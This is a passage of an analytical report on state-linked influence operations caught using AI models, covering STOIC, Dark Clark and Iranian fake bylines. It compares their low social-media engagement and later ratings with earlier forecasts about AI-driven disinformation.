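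A ministry spokesman denied it, telling the Jewish news agency JNS in *J'lem pans 'NYT' story accusing it of covert campaign to influence Congress* that the ministry "does not engage in disinformation campaigns" and had no connection with STOIC. Stoll reported in *'Absolute Lies'* that the minister, Amichai Chikli, called the story "absolute lies whose purpose is harming Israel". Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to the United States, took the story seriously and called for an Israeli investigation.

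FakeReporter's technical evidence connects the websites to STOIC but not to the ministry, and neither OpenAI nor Meta named a client. The claim about the ministry therefore depends on the newspaper's sources, which outsiders cannot check. Still, the documents and four insiders together are fairly strong evidence, and the denials quoted by JNS and Stoll did not address the documents. The report also does not explain the other campaigns. The Histadrut told Calcalist that it had never hired STOIC.

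If the $2 million figure is right, the ministry got little for its money. FakeReporter counted more than 40,000 followers across X, Facebook and Instagram, many of which may have been bots. Even if all were real people, the budget works out to about $50 per follower.

### Early removal and the Category 2 rating

OpenAI placed the operation in Category 2. Meta said it had removed the network early, before it could build a real audience, so the rating does not show how far STOIC would have got otherwise. STOIC tried to go further by having some of its accounts ask the chief political correspondent of CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, whether she had noticed a post about "Sharia in Canada". If CBC had repeated the claim uncritically, the operation would have reached Category 4.

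Many of STOIC's posts were still on X in June, so engagement there is a partial test of whether early removal explains the campaign's low engagement. In February, months after the campaign began, DFRLab found limited engagement on X. Accounts that DFRLab later tentatively linked to STOIC promoted two hashtags accusing Qatar of buying America. By DFRLab's count, the hashtags received 289 and 66 mentions in April and May 2024. Early removal from Facebook and Instagram cannot explain these weak results on X.

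Similar accounts have occasionally done much better, however. DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* (2024) described another network of more than fifty accounts, with no established link to STOIC. One of its posts had more than 1.1 million views. Some posts drew thousands of replies and likes, apparently including many from real people, although many of the replies were negative. STOIC's poor record on X makes it seem unlikely that its campaign would have done as well, but it might have with a few more months.

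## Low engagement as a test of forecasts about AI disinformation

Well before OpenAI caught propagandists using its models, researchers expected them to adopt language models. Some wrote down what they thought would change, so their forecasts can be compared with the five cases.

### The forecasts

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) made the most detailed forecast. Two of its six authors worked for OpenAI, one of them as a contractor. The paper sorted its predictions by who runs an operation (actors), how they run it (behaviour) and what they publish (content). It expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists and to favour hired firms that automated their writing. Existing tactics would become easier to scale, and new ones might appear, such as chatbots that try to persuade people one at a time. Propagandists who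 knew little of their target's language or culture would be able to produce more credible messages. Messages would also be harder to detect, because operators would no longer need to paste the same text everywhere.

Goldstein and colleagues listed four things that a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute its output, and an audience that the message affects. Cheaper text does not by itself provide a way to distribute it, and they did not predict that audiences would grow.

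One of the six, Micah Musser, estimated the savings separately. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used reported wages and quotas at Russian troll farms to put the average cost of a human-written post at about 44 cents. Generating a post with a model cost about one cent. Most operators would still want a person to check the output, so the cost of a usable post in Musser's model is:

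(cost of reviewing one output + cost of generating it) ÷ share of outputs that are usable

Suppose a worker can review posts five times as fast as she can write them, which is within Musser's range of two to ten times. Reviewing one output then costs 8.8 cents, or 9.8 cents including generation. If half of the outputs are usable, each usable post costs 19.6 cents, less than half the cost of writing one by hand. The model saves money as long as more than about 22 percent of outputs are usable. Across his range of assumptions, Musser put this threshold at roughly 25 percent and the largest savings at about 70 percent.

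These savings apply only to writing, and Musser warned that some operations may spend more on maintaining fake accounts and finding channels for the content than on writing. STOIC is probably an example. Israel's diaspora ministry reportedly set aside $2 million, which would pay for about 4.5 million comments written by people at 44 cents each. Even if Israeli writers cost ten times as much as Russian ones, it would pay for 450,000, far more than a network of several hundred accounts is likely to need.

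In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, because false content was already plentiful and most people consumed little of it. In their view, demand limits how much misinformation people consume, so producing more of it should change little. They also doubted that better writing or personalised messages would make much difference.

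### What the five cases bear out

| Forecast by Goldstein and colleagues | Evidence from the five operations |
|---|---|
| More, and more varied, propagandists | None: outsiders had already described four of the five |
| A larger role for hired firms | Weak: STOIC was one, but such firms are older than language models |
| Larger campaigns | Some: models wrote comments and articles in batches, alongside human work |
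| Cheaper versions of existing tactics | Strong: operators used models to translate, proofread, summarise and fix code |
| New tactics | None: propagandists had staged conversations and invented people before |
| More credible and persuasive messages | Mixed: the language often improved, but nobody measured persuasion |
| Propaganda that is harder to detect | Mostly against: Bad Grammar posted refusal messages, and STOIC's accounts repeated whole sentences |

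The forecasts about volume, language and labour were the most accurate. In an NPR interview carried by LAist, Nimmo said that AI let these operators produce more and translate better. Two of the forecasters, Josh Goldstein and Renée DiResta, similarly wrote in *MIT Technology Review* in June 2024 that AI had given propagandists a productivity boost. They praised OpenAI for its disclosure and urged other AI companies to be as open.

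Varied wording may make AI-generated posts harder to find, but the forecast about detection left out the fact that the developer of a hosted model can find the account that requested them.

Low engagement counts against the idea that a large volume of easily produced text is enough to win a large audience, which Simon, Altay and Mercier were answering. It does not refute any of the claims in the table, which are less crude.

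### Cheap text and scarce distribution

OpenAI attributes the low engagement to a lack of distribution, which AI did not provide even though it made text easier to produce. Nimmo told NPR that operators without a credible way to put content in front of people will struggle, however easily they can generate it. Bad Grammar could write a hundred comments as easily as ten, but it posted them under other people's Telegram posts from accounts that nobody followed.

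Volume can sometimes make up for poor distribution. Suppose each post has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going viral, independently of the others. An operation that publishes 1,000 posts has about a 1 percent chance of at least one viral post, while one that publishes 100,000 has about a 63 percent chance. Spamouflage's Harlan Report persona may have benefited from such luck, although nobody showed that AI had increased its output. Extra posts don't help if only the operation's own accounts see them.

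The sceptics instead blame a shortage of demand, which would remain even if the operators found good channels. The five cases contain some evidence for each view. Most of Spamouflage's posts apparently reached nobody, which is a distribution problem. Doppelganger's memes on 9GAG and many of STOIC's comments did reach real people, who voted them down or called them propaganda, so better distribution would have shown those posts to more people who disliked them.

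Neither explanation is about how well AI persuades people who are already listening. That is a separate question from reach, and Hackenburg and colleagues reported strong results for AI on it in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026).

### Whether the models added any audience

OpenAI summed up its finding as "no significant audience increase due to our services". This statement combines an observation that few real people engaged with the content and a causal claim that the models had not significantly enlarged the audience.

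The low engagement partly supports the causal claim, because an operation cannot gain more readers from AI than it has in total. IUVM's social media accounts had at most 360 followers, so the models cannot have brought in more than 360. Where the counts are complete, OpenAI could therefore rule out a large gain without any comparison, but some counts were incomplete. For example, OpenAI published no visitor numbers for IUVM's website, and the platforms had already disabled many of STOIC's accounts.

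The models could have increased an operation's audience even if total engagement stayed low. If they had doubled its real audience from 40 people to 80, OpenAI would still have seen low engagement and given the operation the same rating. But the prospect of doubling an audience would matter a great deal to a propagandist who already had a million readers and was deciding whether to adopt AI.

To measure AI's effect on engagement, researchers would have to compare an operation's audience before and after it adopted AI, or compare AI-written and human-written posts from the same accounts. Nobody did this properly for the five operations. Spamouflage's accounts published both kinds of text but had too few readers for a useful comparison.

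In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied another operation, a Russian-linked website, before and after it began using AI. The site published more and covered a wider range of subjects, and participants in a survey experiment found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. These findings support the forecasts about volume and labour, but they do not establish whether AI brought the site more readers.

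### Operations that OpenAI could not see

The five operations are also a poor sample of AI-assisted propaganda, because OpenAI had caught all of them and some had been very careless. More careful operators might do better and stay hidden. But an operation with millions of real readers tends to attract journalists and platform investigators, whichever model it uses. A small operation aimed at a few officials could escape notice much more easily, and so could the use of AI in a large operation that investigators already know about.

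OpenAI could observe only its own hosted models, and evidence that propagandists also use others has grown since 2024. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites run by Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation. Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, had concluded that the operators probably ran modified versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models on their own computers.

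Icard and colleagues tested this by having models rewrite text, because a model tends to change AI-written text less than human-written text. They had seven models rewrite the propaganda and a set of articles by French journalists, then measured how many characters each model changed. All three of the suspected Llama models changed the propaganda less than the articles, as expected if Insikt Group's conclusion was right. But so did a model from the French company Mistral and another model based on it, and the difference was largest for Mistral's model. Of the other two models, one changed the propaganda more than the articles and the other showed no clear difference.

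The test therefore supports the claim that the operators used Llama, but it does not single out that model. It also could not rule out a hosted model, because all seven models tested were open-weight. The evidence that some AI had written the articles is much stronger. On 50 of the 84 websites, the operators had published scraps of the model's instructions or its comments on them. One article included a model-generated checklist confirming that the text condemned the French and Ukrainian presidents and was favourable to Vladimir Putin. These operators were as careless as Bad Grammar's, which suggests that the operations OpenAI caught were not unusually careless. The study by Icard and colleagues shows that OpenAI's sample was incomplete, but it does not show that the missing operations were more successful, because it did not measure how many people read the articles.

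Musser had anticipated this problem, calculating that monitoring a hosted model would cost propagandists little if they could switch to an open-weight one. The Chinese "cyber special operations" that OpenAI described in February 2026 also ran open-weight models locally. Other operations move between companies. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI linked an operation exposed by Anthropic to a group that OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

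Public engagement also doesn't measure private activity. OpenAI rated the public side of the operation behind Focus Lens News at the low end of Category 2, but had too little evidence to judge the impact of the operation's social engineering, or attempts to deceive particular people directly. Early removal can also keep an operation's engagement lower than it might otherwise have been, as may have happened with STOIC.

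Finally, OpenAI has an interest in the result. A finding that propagandists use its models and gain little from them makes the company look vigilant and its product look fairly harmless. Outside confirmation would therefore help, and Meta's report from the same week provides some. Franklin and colleagues had seen no new AI-driven tactics that would prevent Meta from disrupting the networks behind them. Meta can see posts on its own apps regardless of which model wrote them, so it does not share OpenAI's main limitation. But this finding concerns Meta's ability to remove networks, not the size of their audiences, and Meta may have a similar interest because it also develops AI models.

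### The later ratings

OpenAI continued to rate operations after May 2024, and some did much better than the first five.

| Reported | Operation | Category | How it reached people, or tried to |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Stop News (Russia) | 3, later lowered to 2 | Imitation news sites and supposed media partnerships |
| February 2025 | Sponsored Discontent (China) | 4 | Articles in Latin American news outlets |
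| August 2026 | International Burke Institute (Russia) | Low 3 | A supposed think tank and Telegram channels |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines (Iran), comments | 2 | Social media posts |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines (Iran), articles | 4 | Editors who published invented journalists |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark (Russia) | 5 | Deceived schools, the press and a politician |

The ratings are approximate. OpenAI had placed Stop News in Category 3 largely because British websites appeared to have agreed to carry its material. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, and independent researchers later found that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add the content without permission. OpenAI therefore lowered the rating in *Operation "Stop News"* (2025). By then the operation was also using another company's AI to create a newsreader for its videos. The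 newsreader's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos further.

Operations that relied on social media comments continued to do badly. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described a Chinese campaign that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices, and found no evidence that it had achieved meaningful breakout. OpenAI has an especially clear interest in this case because it depends on those data centres and the campaign was feeding a real public debate about them.

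The International Burke Institute did slightly better with very little help from OpenAI's models. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts that promoted the institute's website. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the site were copies of work published elsewhere. The associated Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

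In October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, which gave the Russian operation Dark Clark OpenAI's first Category 5 rating, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) described Dark Clark as the widest-reaching operation that OpenAI had found.

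Dark Clark's operators claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. After a Polish report on the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland. OpenAI did not accept the operators' claims at face value, because they also took credit for events they had not caused, but the press coverage and the politician's response were real.

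Very little of that reach seems to have come from AI. The story spread because a school believed an email, newspapers reported a real event, and a politician reacted to a subject that already divided Poles and Ukrainians. A person could easily have written the email. OpenAI found that the operators had used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. The operators also ran a research centre whose staff in Latin America apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the staff appeared to have produced much of the centre's published research themselves.

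AI did contribute to other parts of the campaign. According to Antoniuk, the operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio clips, and some of this material spread online. Some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

The Iranian operation is a better test of the distribution argument, because the same operators used the same models in two ways. They generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. They also polished long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and drafted emails offering them to editors under seven invented names. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. One of these outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though far fewer people may have read any given article.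 A persona also posted on at least one site that required no editor's approval, the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site.

Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI saw the same pattern across the 30 influence operations it had exposed since 2024, with those that got their content into real media tending to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This pattern partly follows from how the ratings are defined, because Category 4 depends on media coverage. The contrast between the Iranian comments and articles is still striking and fits Nimmo's explanation.

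It also complicates that explanation, because editors decide whether to publish an article partly by how it reads, so good writing can help an article reach an audience. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University and was one of Wack's co-authors, told NPR that AI had not only saved the Iranians work but also helped them write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought a similar operation would have found this much harder a few years earlier. Goldstein and colleagues had predicted that AI would give this advantage to propagandists writing in a foreign language, and here it probably did bring in readers.
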